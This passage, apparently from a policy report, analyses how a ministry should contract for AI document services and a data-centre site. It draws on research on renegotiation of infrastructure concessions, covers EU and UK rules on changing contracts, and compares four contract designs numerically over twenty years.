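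| A measure is aimed at the supplier | The ministry pays for work done and the documented cost of closing the service | The ministry pays the full termination payment |
| A measure responds to the supplier's own failure | The supplier pays the ministry's switching cost, up to a cap | The ministry pays no compensation |

The firm's loss is its unrecovered cost minus what the site is worth to someone else. After five years, a general law that stopped AI work but left other tenants willing to rent the building would cost the ministry 36 million. If no tenants remained, it would cost 87 million. A measure aimed at the firm would cost 72 million, because other tenants could still use the site.

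The service supplier bears most of the cost of general laws because it can adapt one product for all its customers. The site's owner cannot spread its loss this way, but sharing the loss still gives it a reason to design a building that others could use. If the owner again estimates a 2% yearly chance of a law that makes the site worthless, it will ask for rent of about 22.1 million a year, halfway between what it would ask with full compensation and with none.

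Deciding whether a law is aimed at a supplier will cause the most arguments. A safety law for the most capable models might affect only two or three developers, so a test based only on the number of firms affected would wrongly classify a sensible law as aimed at them. Under the draft, the test is whether the law's criteria fit its purpose. That wording still leaves room for dispute. A foreign supplier may also have a claim under an investment treaty, regardless of the contract's terms.

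Each contract adds to the cost of a later law. If ten ministries had identical sites, a pause that emptied all of them would cost the government 870 million after five years. The treasury should therefore keep a public list of these promises and pay any compensation centrally, so that it does not come out of the budget of the ministry responsible for AI safety.

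## Preparing for renegotiation

A clause on changes in the law removes one reason to reopen a contract, but others will remain. The best evidence of how soon the ministry or its suppliers will want different terms comes from contracts for roads, water systems and power plants.

### How often the parties reopen contracts

*Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004), a World Bank study of Latin America and the Caribbean, provides the most cited count of renegotiations. It includes only significant changes that the contract had not provided for, which excludes scheduled price reviews. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2006) examines transport and water concessions from the same data more closely, and *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts* (Guasch, Benitez and colleagues, 2014) updates the regional renegotiation rates.

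The Global Infrastructure Hub, which the G20 governments set up, examined projects worldwide that secured financing between 2005 and 2015. *Renegotiations* (2014), a chapter of a textbook by Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, gives the highest renegotiation rate, which is for Chile.

| Study | Contracts | Share reopened | Average time to renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guasch (2004) | 942 in 17 countries, mid-1980s to 2000 | 30% (transport 55%, water 74%) | 2.2 years |
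| Guasch and colleagues (2006) | 307 in transport and water, five countries, 1989 to 2000 | 53% | 3.5 years |
| Guasch and colleagues (2014) | Latin America, number not given | 68% (transport 78%, water 87%) | 1 year |
| Global Infrastructure Hub | 146 worldwide | 33% | 3.6 years |
| *Renegotiations* | 50 in Chile, 1992 to 2005 | 94% (47 contracts) | Not given |

The number of Chilean contracts renegotiated is slightly uncertain. *La Renegociación de Concesiones y la Nueva Ley* (Engel, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) gives 44 of 50 by the end of 2007, while the textbook gives 47 by a year earlier. On either count, the parties renegotiated about nine in ten contracts.

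Much of the variation in renegotiation rates comes from the age of the contracts. Only 50 of the Global Infrastructure Hub's 146 projects had been running for more than eight years. Its data suggest that almost 20% of projects are renegotiated by their fourth year and 45% by their tenth. The worldwide renegotiation rate of 33% therefore understates what a ministry should expect over twenty years.

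Renegotiation rates also vary by sector. The parties reopened only three of the 273 telecommunications contracts in Guasch's sample and 25 of the 256 energy contracts. Without telecommunications, the overall rate rises from 30% to 41.5%. Guasch attributes the low rates to competition, because a government with several possible suppliers can refuse a firm's demands, whereas a city usually has one water company. But competition is only one possible reason. Most of the telecommunications deals were outright sales, not concessions. Governments awarded most energy contracts by direct negotiation, and contracts awarded that way were seldom renegotiated in any sector.

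The share of contracts reopened is also a poor measure of how much they changed. *Soft budgets and endogenous renegotiations in transport PPPs* (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic) compared 59 highway concessions in Chile, Colombia and Peru. The parties reopened 85% of the contracts in Chile and 84% in Colombia, but the sums they renegotiated each year averaged 1.3% of the original investment in Chile and 9.5% in Colombia. A ministry comparing its record with other countries' should track the sums renegotiated as well as the number of changes.

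### Good and bad renegotiations

Some changes to a contract benefit both sides. A city may need an unforeseen extra lane, and the firm already on site may be the cheapest builder. Renegotiation can also save governments money. From 2013, Portugal renegotiated 16 road contracts, cutting the scope of the work, the engineering standards and the shareholders' returns. It expected to save €6.6 billion, or 22% of its payments, although most of the new terms still awaited approval in September 2014.

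On average, though, Guasch found that the changes favoured the firms. Prices rose in 62% of the renegotiated contracts and fell in 19%, and in 69% firms got more time to make their promised investments. These talks took place without competitors, so nothing forced firms to offer their best terms. The Global Infrastructure Hub's results were more balanced, with 13 price rises and 10 price cuts among 48 renegotiations.

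The timing also suggests that surprises may not cause most renegotiations. If they did, renegotiations should build up over the life of a contract, but in Guasch's data, 85% came within four years of the award, in contracts that were supposed to run for 15 to 30 years.

### Low bids and new information

Some contracts are renegotiated early because the winning firm bid a price it did not expect to keep. Suppose one firm can run the ministry's document service for 90 million a year and bids that amount for a five-year contract. A rival would need 95 million a year, but it is good at renegotiating and expects to raise its annual price by 15 million after the first year, so it can break even with a bid of 83 million. The ministry chooses the lower bid and pays 475 million over five years, 25 million more than the first firm would have charged.

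Guasch's data fit this account. Outside telecommunications, the parties renegotiated 46% of contracts awarded by competition and 8% of those negotiated directly. The lower rate does not show that direct negotiation is better, because a firm that already has generous terms has little reason to ask for more. The parties also renegotiated 60% of contracts awarded to the bidder offering users the lowest price, compared with 11% of those awarded to the bidder offering the government the largest payment. A firm that has paid a large sum at the start would lose it by leaving, so its threats to leave are weaker.

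Some bidders are honestly wrong about their costs, and others learn new information after signing. Higher costs were the most common cause of renegotiation in the Global Infrastructure Hub's sample, accounting for 17 of the 48 cases. Changes in policy or regulation caused nine, and wrong forecasts of demand caused five.

The type of price control matters as well. A price cap limits what the firm can charge, so the firm bears any rise in its costs. Under rate-of-return regulation, the price moves with costs so that the firm earns an agreed profit. Guasch found that the parties reopened 42% of contracts with price caps and 13% of those with rate-of-return regulation. They reopened 17% of contracts where a regulator existed and 61% where none did.

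Guasch, Laffont and Straub tested whether these differences hold after accounting for country, sector, economic shocks and the choice of contract, focusing on renegotiations that governments started. A price cap raised the estimated probability of such a renegotiation by 12 to 15 percentage points, probably because governments stepped in to relax caps that were too tight. Having a regulator lowered the probability, but this effect was weaker in the tests that corrected for the choice of contract.

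In the earlier shortage example, the cap in the ministry's price clause cost the supplier 34 million over five years. The ministry should expect a supplier in that position to ask for relief, and should decide in advance how much it would give.

### Elections and spending that budgets do not show

Governments reopen contracts for political reasons too. In the 307 concessions, 79% of the renegotiations that governments started came after the first national election following the award. An election raised the estimated chance of a government starting a renegotiation by about ten percentage points, but had no significant effect on renegotiations that firms started. In Pernambuco, Brazil, the state government cut the charges on a toll road shortly before an election. In 1995, a new provincial government in Tucumán, Argentina, tried to limit agreed increases in water prices, and the firm left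 a year later.

Studies disagree about which side usually starts renegotiation. Guasch reported that firms requested 61% of renegotiations and governments 26%. In the smaller sample from the same database, governments started 94 of 162 (58%). The samples differ, but firms also led in Guasch's separate figures for transport and water, so the two studies probably classified the requests differently. The Global Infrastructure Hub found an even split.

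Engel, Fischer and Galetovic offer an explanation for renegotiations that both sides want. Their model has two periods with an election between them. Suppose a government has 100 to spend over both periods, and spending 50 in each would serve voters best. The government benefits from spending in the second period only if it wins the election, so it wants to spend more in the first. If its chance of winning is one half and each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, it prefers to spend 67 in the first period and 33 in the second.

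Parliament limits spending in the first period to 50. The government has to stay within that limit under an ordinary building contract, but under a public-private partnership (PPP) it can sign a contract for 50 and then ask the firm to build another 17, to be repaid after the election. The firm agrees because its contract also binds the next government. In effect, the firm lends the government 17, and the loan does not appear in the budget.

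The model also explains low bids. Suppose every bidder expects to earn an extra 5 from negotiating the added work without competition. They compete for that profit, so the winner bids 45 for the original work. It later receives 22 for added work worth 17, and the government has still committed 67 in total. If the law required competitive bidding for the added work, the low bids would disappear, but the government could still spend 67.

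After floods in Santiago in 2001, for example, Chile's government had three motorway concessionaires build storm drains. The work cost hundreds of millions of dollars, with payments starting several years later. The government also needed a road around the port city of San Antonio, and the president had promised not to charge a toll on it. The government added the eight-kilometre road to an existing motorway contract for about $45 million and raised the motorway's tolls to pay for it.

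Chile's wider record is consistent with the model. The 2008 study counted 148 renegotiations, which added $2.8 billion to contracts originally worth $8.5 billion. The public works ministry started 66 of the 78 that it settled directly with firms, and new work made up most of the value. Only 35% of the money in those direct settlements was due while the government that agreed to them was in office. Most contracts capped additional spending, but 16 exceeded the cap during construction, and their extra investment was more than four times the limit.

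These facts do not prove the motive. A badly planned road also needs early changes, as Engel and colleagues acknowledge, and a builder with equipment on site may be the sensible choice. They propose counting the whole value of a PPP, including later additions, as public investment when the government commits to it, which would be useful even if poor planning were the main cause. Britain had a similar rule in the 1980s, which required private finance for public infrastructure to replace an equal amount of public spending, but later abandoned it.

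### What a change costs

Even a justified contract change costs more than the work it adds. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (2014), Patrick Bajari, Stephanie Houghton and Steven Tadelis estimated this extra cost for highway paving in California. They compared firms' bids with the changes that later took place, and inferred how much the firms had added for disruption and disputes. These adaptation costs were 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid, considerably more than the firms' profit margins.

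At that rate, adaptation would add 15 to 28 million to a 200 million contract for building the ministry's site. Taxpayers bear this cost even when the contractor pays for the disruption, because contractors expect it and raise their bids. A ministry can therefore justify spending several million on better drawings and ground surveys before it invites bids. The estimate applies less well to AI services, since changing software does not leave a paving crew idle, though it may take engineers away from other customers.

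The 2014 update gives a rougher estimate for the whole process, putting the cost of disputes and renegotiations at 3 to 15% of the investment. It also reports that uncertainty about them adds two to four percentage points to the cost of capital. On the ministry's site, a return of 10% instead of 8% would raise the annual rent from 20.4 million to 23.5 million, and a return of 12% would raise it to 26.8 million.

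### Which findings are likely to carry over to AI

The finding on competition probably applies to AI services. A supplier of document summaries has little power to demand new terms if the ministry keeps a rival supplier approved. A firm that runs the only secure data centre on government land is in a bargaining position closer to a water company's, and the ministry should prepare for its demands accordingly.

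The hidden-spending problem will be greatest in data centres and power supplies, where a firm invests first and the government pays over many years. It hardly arises when a ministry pays each month for the documents it has sent for processing. A take-or-pay clause would bring the problem back, because it commits later budgets.

Infrastructure firms most often face rising costs, but the cost of a given AI capability has fallen quickly. The ministry may therefore be more likely than a road authority to ask for a change, and a supplier whose profit grows each year under a fixed price has no reason to agree. Only terms already in the contract will help the ministry then. Chip rents can rise, however, so a supplier of computing may be the first to ask for a change.

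Renegotiation may also come sooner for AI contracts than for road contracts, because new uses for AI appear faster than new uses for roads. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out within a year of signing their agreement, though one case is not enough to establish a rate.

AI firms may welcome contracts that allow for change. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies about working with the US Defense Department. They preferred agreements that the two sides could negotiate and revise over time, rather than contracts with fixed requirements. However, those answers concern what attracts a company to a deal, and the same flexibility can later help the company raise the price.

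### A procedure for AI agreements

The ministry should first replace as many renegotiations as possible with scheduled reviews, and state in advance what the two sides will examine and which terms can change. They could review the document service every six months, at the same time as the caseworkers' test. For the site, a review every five years is enough. Colombia and Peru ban renegotiation in the first years of a concession, and the ministry could ban it for the first three years of the site contract. The document service needs a different control, because a three-year ban would last longer than most AI service contracts of a suitable length.

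Measurable triggers provide one. Each assumption that the ministry wrote down before signing can become a trigger with a response already agreed:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Two rivals score at least ten points above the supplier on the ministry's test, twice in a row | The supplier has 90 days to catch up, after which the ministry can leave without a termination payment |
| Volume runs below 15 million or above 30 million documents a year for six months | The minimum purchase and the price per document move along a scale in the contract |
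| New lenders charge the supplier twice its original interest rate | The supplier provides a bank guarantee, and the ministry sends more documents to its second supplier |
| Chips need more power per rack than the building can deliver | The site's owner quotes a price for the upgrade, and the ministry can invite other bids |

A trigger must be larger than the measurement error. Two suppliers that would each pass 85% of documents in the long run could easily score four points apart by chance on separate samples of 500. A ten-point gap in two consecutive tests is very unlikely to be due to chance.

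Requests outside these triggers should go to an independent panel that both sides choose at signing, for example an engineer, an accountant and a lawyer. Chilean firms that took disputes to conciliation or arbitration asked for about $1.1 billion and received $490 million. The share awarded ranged from 2% in airport cases to 87% on the main north-south highway. Some of that range must reflect the strength of the claims, but a panel still needs a clear rule. Guasch and colleagues recommend that a change should leave the present value of the deal the same for both sides and should not move risks from one to the other.

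A fee for requesting renegotiation would discourage weak requests. Guasch suggests that a firm should pay a significant sum with each request and get it back if the request succeeds. The ministry should pay the same fee from its own budget, since governments also make opportunistic requests.

Before it signs, the ministry could deal with suspiciously low bids by requiring a guarantee equal to the gap between the two lowest bids. In the earlier example, that is 7 million a year, or 35 million over five years. A supplier that threatened to walk away unless the price rose would forfeit that sum. Chile has had fewer renegotiations in concessions that last until the firm has earned a set amount, according to *Public-Private Partnerships: Some Lessons after 30 Years*, a Cato Institute article.

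The existing supplier should not automatically get additional work. If the ministry wants a translation service as well as summaries, it can ask several firms to bid. It can let the supplier match the best offer only if no rival could connect to the supplier's system at reasonable cost. For a new hall at the site, the owner could manage the construction but would have to choose the builder by open competition.

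The ministry should publish each request, the panel's advice and the final terms, with security details removed, because publication makes a bad change harder to hide. Chile put the information on all its concession renegotiations online in 2007, which is why researchers know much more about its contracts than about those of richer countries.

Finally, the treasury should count the full amount of each new commitment against the investment budget for the year the ministry makes it. Suppose a minister asks the site's owner to add a 60 million computing hall, repaid through higher rent over 15 years at 8%. The rent rises by 7 million a year, or 105 million in total. If an election is two years away, the present government pays only 14 million. If the full 60 million counted against this year's budget, the minister would have to give up something else or ask parliament for the money. The treasury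 should enforce this rule, because the ministry that wants the hall is unlikely to do so.

### Guiding principles

Rules and triggers still leave gaps. In 2008 Oliver Hart and John Moore argued that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. When an unforeseen event leaves the contract open to interpretation, each side tends to expect the interpretation that favors it. A disappointed side may then do only the minimum the contract requires, which Hart and Moore call shading. An AI supplier might answer questions slowly or send its least experienced engineers without breaching the contract.

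Laboratory experiments by Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder (2011) supported the idea. Sellers deliberately lowered quality more often under flexible contracts than under rigid ones. A flexible AI agreement could therefore spare the ministry an outdated price but still give it a worse service.

In *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness* (2019), David Frydlinger and Hart propose that the parties write guiding principles into the contract before a dispute arises, and use them to settle questions that its terms do not answer. The six principles are loyalty, equity, honesty, reciprocity, autonomy and integrity. Honesty, for example, would require the supplier to tell the ministry when a cheaper model could do the same work, and equity would require the two sides to divide the saving according to what each had contributed and risked.

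In the Harvard Business Review, Frydlinger, Hart and Kate Vitasek described the results at several organisations. They reported that Dell and FedEx cut the costs of their joint operation by 42% within two years of adopting such a contract. These cases cannot show how an average government contract would fare, because the parties chose the method and advisers who promote it reported the results.

Principles are a weak basis for changing a public contract, because an auditor will find it hard to tell whether an official who gave a supplier a better price out of "equity" was doing a favour. The ministry can use principles to guide daily cooperation and the panel's reasoning, but should require the panel's published advice for any change in price, length or scope. In Europe it must also check whether the change is legal.

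### Legal limits on changing a contract

Under the EU's procurement directive of 2014, a substantial change to a contract requires a new tender. A change is substantial if, for example, it would have attracted other bidders, shifts the economic balance in the supplier's favour or extends the scope considerably. The main exceptions are:

- The original tender documents provided for the change in a clear, precise and unequivocal review clause.
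- The buyer needs additional work from the same supplier, and changing supplier is impractical for economic or technical reasons and would cause serious inconvenience or duplicated costs.
- A diligent buyer could not have foreseen the circumstances.

The last two exceptions generally limit each increase to half the contract's original value. Another exception allows small changes, but it covers a national ministry's services only up to about €140,000, which is trivial in a contract worth 100 million a year.

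A ministry would struggle to argue that cheaper or better AI models were unforeseeable, so it should rely on the review clause. A clause that says the parties "may adapt the service to technological progress" is probably too vague. A clause is much more likely to be specific enough if it names the test, the size of the price change and the functions that the ministry may add.

Reducing a contract can be as risky as extending it, since other firms might have bid for the smaller contract. Danish authorities ordered a communications system for the emergency services worth about 527 million kroner. When the project ran into trouble, they agreed with the supplier to settle for a much smaller radio system and some servers, together worth about 85 million kroner. In *Finn Frogne* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that even a settlement of a genuine dispute required a new tender if it changed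 the contract substantially and the original documents had not provided for it.

The UK's Procurement Act 2023 replaced the British version of these rules for procurements that began after 24 February 2025. Changing the length of a contract by more than 10% now counts as substantial, so a four-month extension to a three-year contract would exceed the limit. The Act keeps exceptions similar to the EU's and adds one for known risks. A buyer may change the contract without a new tender if a risk materialises that it named in the tender documents but could not deal with in the contract itself. Further conditions apply, and the change is generally limited to half the contract's value. A British ministry should therefore include its list of assumptions in the tender documents. It must also publish a notice before making most changes, which gives rival suppliers a chance to object.

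## Four designs for one agreement, compared in numbers

The ministry's choices about length, splitting, price and exit combine into one agreement, and the cheapest combination depends on what happens to the market. The ministry can compare four designs for its document service and site over twenty years:

- Design A is one twenty-year contract for the site, power and AI service, at a fixed price.
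- Design B is a series of five-year contracts. The ministry pays off the site during the first one, owns it from then on, and invites new bids for the service every five years.
- Design C is a twenty-year contract for the site and power, with a separate service contract that the ministry retenders every three years.
- Design D is one twenty-year contract for everything, with a yearly benchmark for the service price and a termination payment that declines as the firm recovers the cost of the site.

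Design B lasts five years, which *Spotting concrete boats*, from the US think tank Niskanen Center, describes as the default for most American government contracts, with one base year and four option years. An agency can decline each option, so those contracts are easier to leave than design B, which commits the ministry for all five years.

### The assumptions

The comparison uses four futures. In the first, the market price of the service falls 30% a year from 100 million. In the second, it stays at 100 million. In the third, it doubles to 200 million in years four to six and then returns to 100 million. In the fourth, the price stays at 100 million but the ministry has to replace its supplier at the end of year four.

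A 30% fall is cautious. *The Price of Progress* cites research finding that the price of a given level of performance may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Doubling is also plausible, at least for a ministry that rents chips. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the company's November 2026 earnings call that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, while some customers were renewing leases on older Hopper chips, the H100's generation, at up to twice the original price (东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026)).

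The other assumptions are:

- The site costs 200 million. At 8% interest, the ministry pays 20.4 million a year over twenty years or 50.1 million a year over five.
- Every new service contract fixes the price at the market level on the day of signing.
- Changing supplier costs 40 million. In designs B and C, the ministry changes supplier at every retender.
- In design D, the benchmark moves the price each year by half the market's percentage change, up or down.
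- The ministry always sends 20 million documents a year, and there is no inflation.

The switching cost is the hardest of these to check. *Measuring and Managing Ex Ante Transaction Costs in Public Sector Contracting* examined 72 contracts from 47 Danish local governments and found that the work before a contract starts cost 2.7% of its value on average, and more for complex services. That would be about 8 million on a three-year contract worth 300 million. The ministry's cost will be higher, because this figure leaves out the move itself. MacKay (2022), in *Contract Duration and the Costs of Market Transactions*, estimated that choosing a supplier again for a standardised product makes up a significant part of US federal agencies' total costs.

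If the ministry replaces the supplier in year four, what it pays for the site depends on the design. Design A has no termination schedule, so the ministry owes the remaining 326 million of site rent and must also pay 22.6 million a year for sixteen years for another site. In design B, it pays the last site instalment and keeps the site. In design C, the site has a separate contract, which is unaffected. In design D, the ministry uses its right to buy the site for the unrecovered cost of 180 million. If it borrows this at 8% over the remaining sixteen years, it repays 20.4 million a year, the same as the old rent.

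### The totals

Each cell adds the cost of the site, the service and changes of supplier, in that order.

| Design | Price falls 30% a year | Price stays flat | Price doubles in years 4 to 6 | Supplier replaced after year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one fixed price | 407 + 2,000 + 0 = 2,407 | 407 + 2,000 + 0 = 2,407 | 407 + 2,000 + 0 = 2,407 | 769 + 2,000 + 40 = 2,809 |
| B: five-year contracts | 250 + 601 + 120 = 971 | 250 + 2,000 + 120 = 2,370 | 250 + 2,500 + 120 = 2,870 | 250 + 2,000 + 160 = 2,410 |
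| C: long site, three-year service | 407 + 456 + 240 = 1,104 | 407 + 2,000 + 240 = 2,647 | 407 + 2,300 + 240 = 2,947 | 407 + 2,000 + 280 = 2,687 |
| D: one contract, yearly benchmark | 407 + 641 + 0 = 1,048 | 407 + 2,000 + 0 = 2,407 | 407 + 2,325 + 0 = 2,732 | 407 + 2,000 + 40 = 2,447 |

*Millions over twenty years, undiscounted. Some totals differ by 1 from the sum of their parts because of rounding.*

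For the falling price, the service costs in the first column come from these sums:

- B: 5 × (100 + 16.8 + 2.8 + 0.5) = 601
- C: 3 × (100 + 34.3 + 11.8 + 4.0 + 1.4 + 0.5) + 2 × 0.2 = 456
- D: 100 × (1 − 0.85²⁰) / 0.15 = 641

If the price falls, the fixed contract costs more than twice as much as any other design. The other three differ by at most 133 million, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the assumptions.

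If the price stays flat, the ministry gains nothing from retendering in these calculations, and design C costs 240 million more than design A because the ministry changes supplier six times. Design B is cheapest only because the ministry pays for the site early.

The fixed price saves the most, between 325 and 540 million, when the market price doubles. Design C costs an extra 300 million whenever the doubling starts, because a three-year rise always includes exactly one of its signing dates. The cost of Design B depends on when the rise happens. If it came in years three to five, the ministry would sign again just after it ended and pay 2,370 million in total. If it came in years four to six, the ministry would sign in year six at the doubled price and pay that price for five years.

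Design D costs more than expected in this future because it changes the ministry's price by half of each percentage change in the market price. When the market price doubles, the ministry's price rises by 50%, from 100 to 150 million a year. When the market price then halves, the ministry's price falls by only 25%, to 112.5 million. The ministry then pays 12.5 million a year too much for fourteen years, or 175 million in total.

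Design A, the fixed price, costs 1,359 million more than design D if prices fall steadily and 325 million less if they double temporarily. If the ministry thinks these are the only two possibilities, design A is cheaper on average than design D only if a doubling is more than four times as likely as a fall. For design A to be cheaper on average than design B, a doubling would have to be about three times as likely as a fall.

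### Paying for the site early

Design B's site costs 157 million less than the others' only because the ministry pays for it sooner. At 8% interest, the two payment schedules are worth the same today. The earlier schedule adds 30 million a year to the ministry's payments during the first five years. If design B spread its site payments over twenty years, it would cost 1,128 million when prices fall, more than designs C and D.

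A ministry that discounts at a lower rate gets a result between the two. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), guidance for British officials, uses 3.5% a year for the first thirty years. At that rate, the totals for a falling price are 838 million for design D, 856 million for B, 879 million for C and 1,761 million for A. The first three are now in a different order and even closer together, but design A still costs about twice as much.

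### Turning points

HM Treasury recommends finding the value at which a key figure would change the decision. In its example, a project with an initial cost of £2 million stops being worthwhile if that cost reaches £2.58 million. The guidance calls this a switching value, but "turning point" is harder to confuse with the cost of switching supplier.

If changing supplier costs *S* million, the totals for a falling price are 851 + 3*S* for design B and 864 + 6*S* for design C. Designs A and D involve no planned changes of supplier, so *S* does not affect their totals.

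| Cost of changing supplier | Order when the price falls, cheapest first |
|---|---|
| Below 31 million | B, C, D, A |
| 31 to 66 million | B, D, C, A |
| 66 to 257 million | D, B, C, A |
| 257 to 519 million | D, B, A, C |
| Above 519 million | D, A, B, C |

The assumed 40 million cost of changing supplier is close to the first turning point, so an error of 9 million could reverse the order of designs C and D. The ministry could get a better estimate by moving part of the work to a rival as a trial. In a flat market, design B is cheaper than designs A and D only if changing supplier costs less than 52 million. If the ministry has to replace its supplier in year four, design C is cheaper than design A as long as each change costs less than 60 million.

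These totals also include retenders that aren't worth doing. By year thirteen of a steady fall, the service costs 1.4 million a year, too little to justify spending 40 million to change supplier. If the ministry stopped retendering after year ten and kept paying the price agreed that year, design C would cost 1,010 million instead of 1,104 million. Skipping the year-sixteen retender in design B would cut the total from 971 to 943 million. A ministry should therefore have the right to retender on a set date but no duty to do so.

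The share of each price change that the benchmark passes on matters as much as the switching cost. With a falling price and a switching cost of 40 million, design D is cheaper than design C when the benchmark passes on more than 45% of each change, and cheaper than design B above 58%. Design D would cost 740 million if the benchmark passed on the whole change, and 1,928 million if it passed on only a tenth, which is still 479 million less than under the fixed price.

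### Three meanings of "half"

A clause that passes on half of a price fall can mean several things. The Treasury's definition, which the National Audit Office quoted in 2007, provides for a price cut "on an agreed cost-sharing basis" when the contractor's costs are above the market's. Under this definition, the two sides decide what they are sharing.

| Wording of the benchmark | Design D if the price falls | Design D if the price doubles |
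|---|---|---|
| Each year the price moves by half the market's percentage change | 1,048 | 2,732 |
| Each year the price closes half the gap between itself and the market | 840 | 2,707 |
| The price is always halfway between the signing price and the market price | 1,574 | 2,557 |

*All figures in millions.*

When prices fall, design D is the cheapest of the four with the second wording, but with the third it costs 470 million more than design C, because the service price cannot drop below 50 million a year. The third wording protects best against a doubling, since the price returns to 100 million afterwards. If the ministry mainly expects prices to fall, it should choose the second wording, which makes up for earlier shortfalls each year.

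The ranking by cost also depends on how fast the market price falls. With the first wording, design D costs less than design B if the market price falls by more than about 39% a year. If it fell by two-thirds a year, design D would cost 707 million, B 873 million and C 959 million. The buyer would still pay the opening price for five years under design B and three years under design C, while design D's price would drop by a third at the start of year two.

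### Quality and security of supply

The table treats every document summary as equally good. A supplier with a fixed price for twenty years has little reason to install a better model, unlike one that has to win the work again. If caseworkers have to redo each failed summary by hand at a cost of 15, the rework costs 45 million a year when 85% of summaries pass and 15 million when 95% pass. Saving 30 million a year would outweigh the whole gap between designs B and C in less than five years. The ministry would save this money only if staff noticed which summaries had failed.

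The fixed price protects the ministry in a shortage only if the supplier keeps its promise. In the doubling future, design A's supplier gives up 300 million that other customers would have paid. If the supplier goes bankrupt or abandons the contract at the end of year four, and the ministry signs another fixed contract for the remaining sixteen years at the market price of 200 million, the total reaches 4,083 million. A short emergency contract would avoid most of that loss, so the ministry should not sign a long fixed-price contract when prices are at their peak just because it is in a hurry.

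The calculations also put the cost of a forced change of supplier at 40 million, the same as a planned one. If no approved rival were ready, the ministry would also have to summarise documents by hand, at an extra cost of 150 million for a nine-month gap. Designs B and C make the ministry deal with rivals regularly, but under designs A and D it could go years without testing one, unless the benchmark required rivals to do real work.

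Design B carries a different risk because the state, once it owns the site, pays for repairs and for replacing worn-out cooling equipment. In the other designs the firm would do this work and charge for it in the rent or a separate fee, so the ministry needs to compare bids that cover the same repairs.

### Bargaining skill

The share of a price change that a benchmark passes on depends on who is negotiating. In the seven British building projects that the National Audit Office studied in summer 2006, the changes first proposed after price testing mostly ranged from a 1% cut to a 19% rise. Negotiation lowered the top of that range to 6%. At one school, it reduced a proposed rise of 26% to 14%. Part of the difference came from small cuts in the service.

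The two sides can also argue about the market price itself. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures of the hourly price of renting an H100 chip in mid-October. An index of actual transactions gave $2.74, while the middle of a sample of advertised prices was $3.53, 29% more. A supplier negotiating a benchmark would naturally propose advertised prices, and a ministry without its own data might accept them.

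Hiring engineers to coordinate separate contracts, at 3 million a year, would add 60 million to the cost of design C. Design D would need fewer engineers but more people who can challenge the supplier's figures every year.

### Growing demand

The most serious omission is again growth in the number of documents. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that the average price of large models fell 39% between October and November, yet total spending rose 8% because paid use grew. Kress said that the number of tokens passing through OpenRouter, a platform that connects customers to many models, had grown 35-fold in a year.

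Suppose the ministry pays per document, the market price falls 30% a year, and the number of documents grows 10% a year. The totals become 1,203 million for design B, 1,253 million for C and 1,545 million for D. If the number of documents grows 20% a year instead, C becomes the cheapest at 1,512 million, while B costs 1,610 million and D costs 2,837 million. Design A would cost 19 billion, which no government would pay, so the ministry would have to renegotiate or stop using the service long before year twenty.

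Design D does so badly here because it passes on only half of each fall in the market price, so the relative gap between the two prices widens every year. By year twenty, its price per document is 40 times the market price. If the number of documents stays constant, this hardly matters, because both prices are tiny by then. With 20% annual growth, the ministry sends 32 times as many documents in the last year as in the first, and overpays for each one. A benchmark that closes part of the gap each year would prevent most of this overpayment.

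### Questions for reviewing a proposed agreement

An official judging a proposed agreement can replace the figures in the main table with the agreement's own and ask:

1. How much does the total fall if the market price drops 30% a year? In design A it stays at 2,407 million, while in the other designs it falls by more than half.
2. What would the supplier lose if the market price doubled, and could it afford that? Design A costs 2,407 million in this future only if the supplier gives up 300 million of income.
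3. What would it cost to replace the supplier after four years, including the site? The total is 2,809 million in design A and 2,447 million in design D, and the gap comes from having a right to buy the site at its unrecovered cost.
4. Has anyone measured the cost of changing supplier? The table assumes 40 million, and the order of designs C and D reverses at 31 million.
5. What share of a price fall reaches the ministry, and how does the contract calculate it? Depending on the wording of "half", design D's 1,048 million becomes 840 or 1,574 million.
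6. Do the bids being compared pay for the site over the same period? Design B's 250 million and the others' 407 million buy the same site.
7. What happens to the total if use grows 20% a year? Design D's 1,048 million becomes 2,837 million, while design C's 1,104 million becomes 1,512 million.
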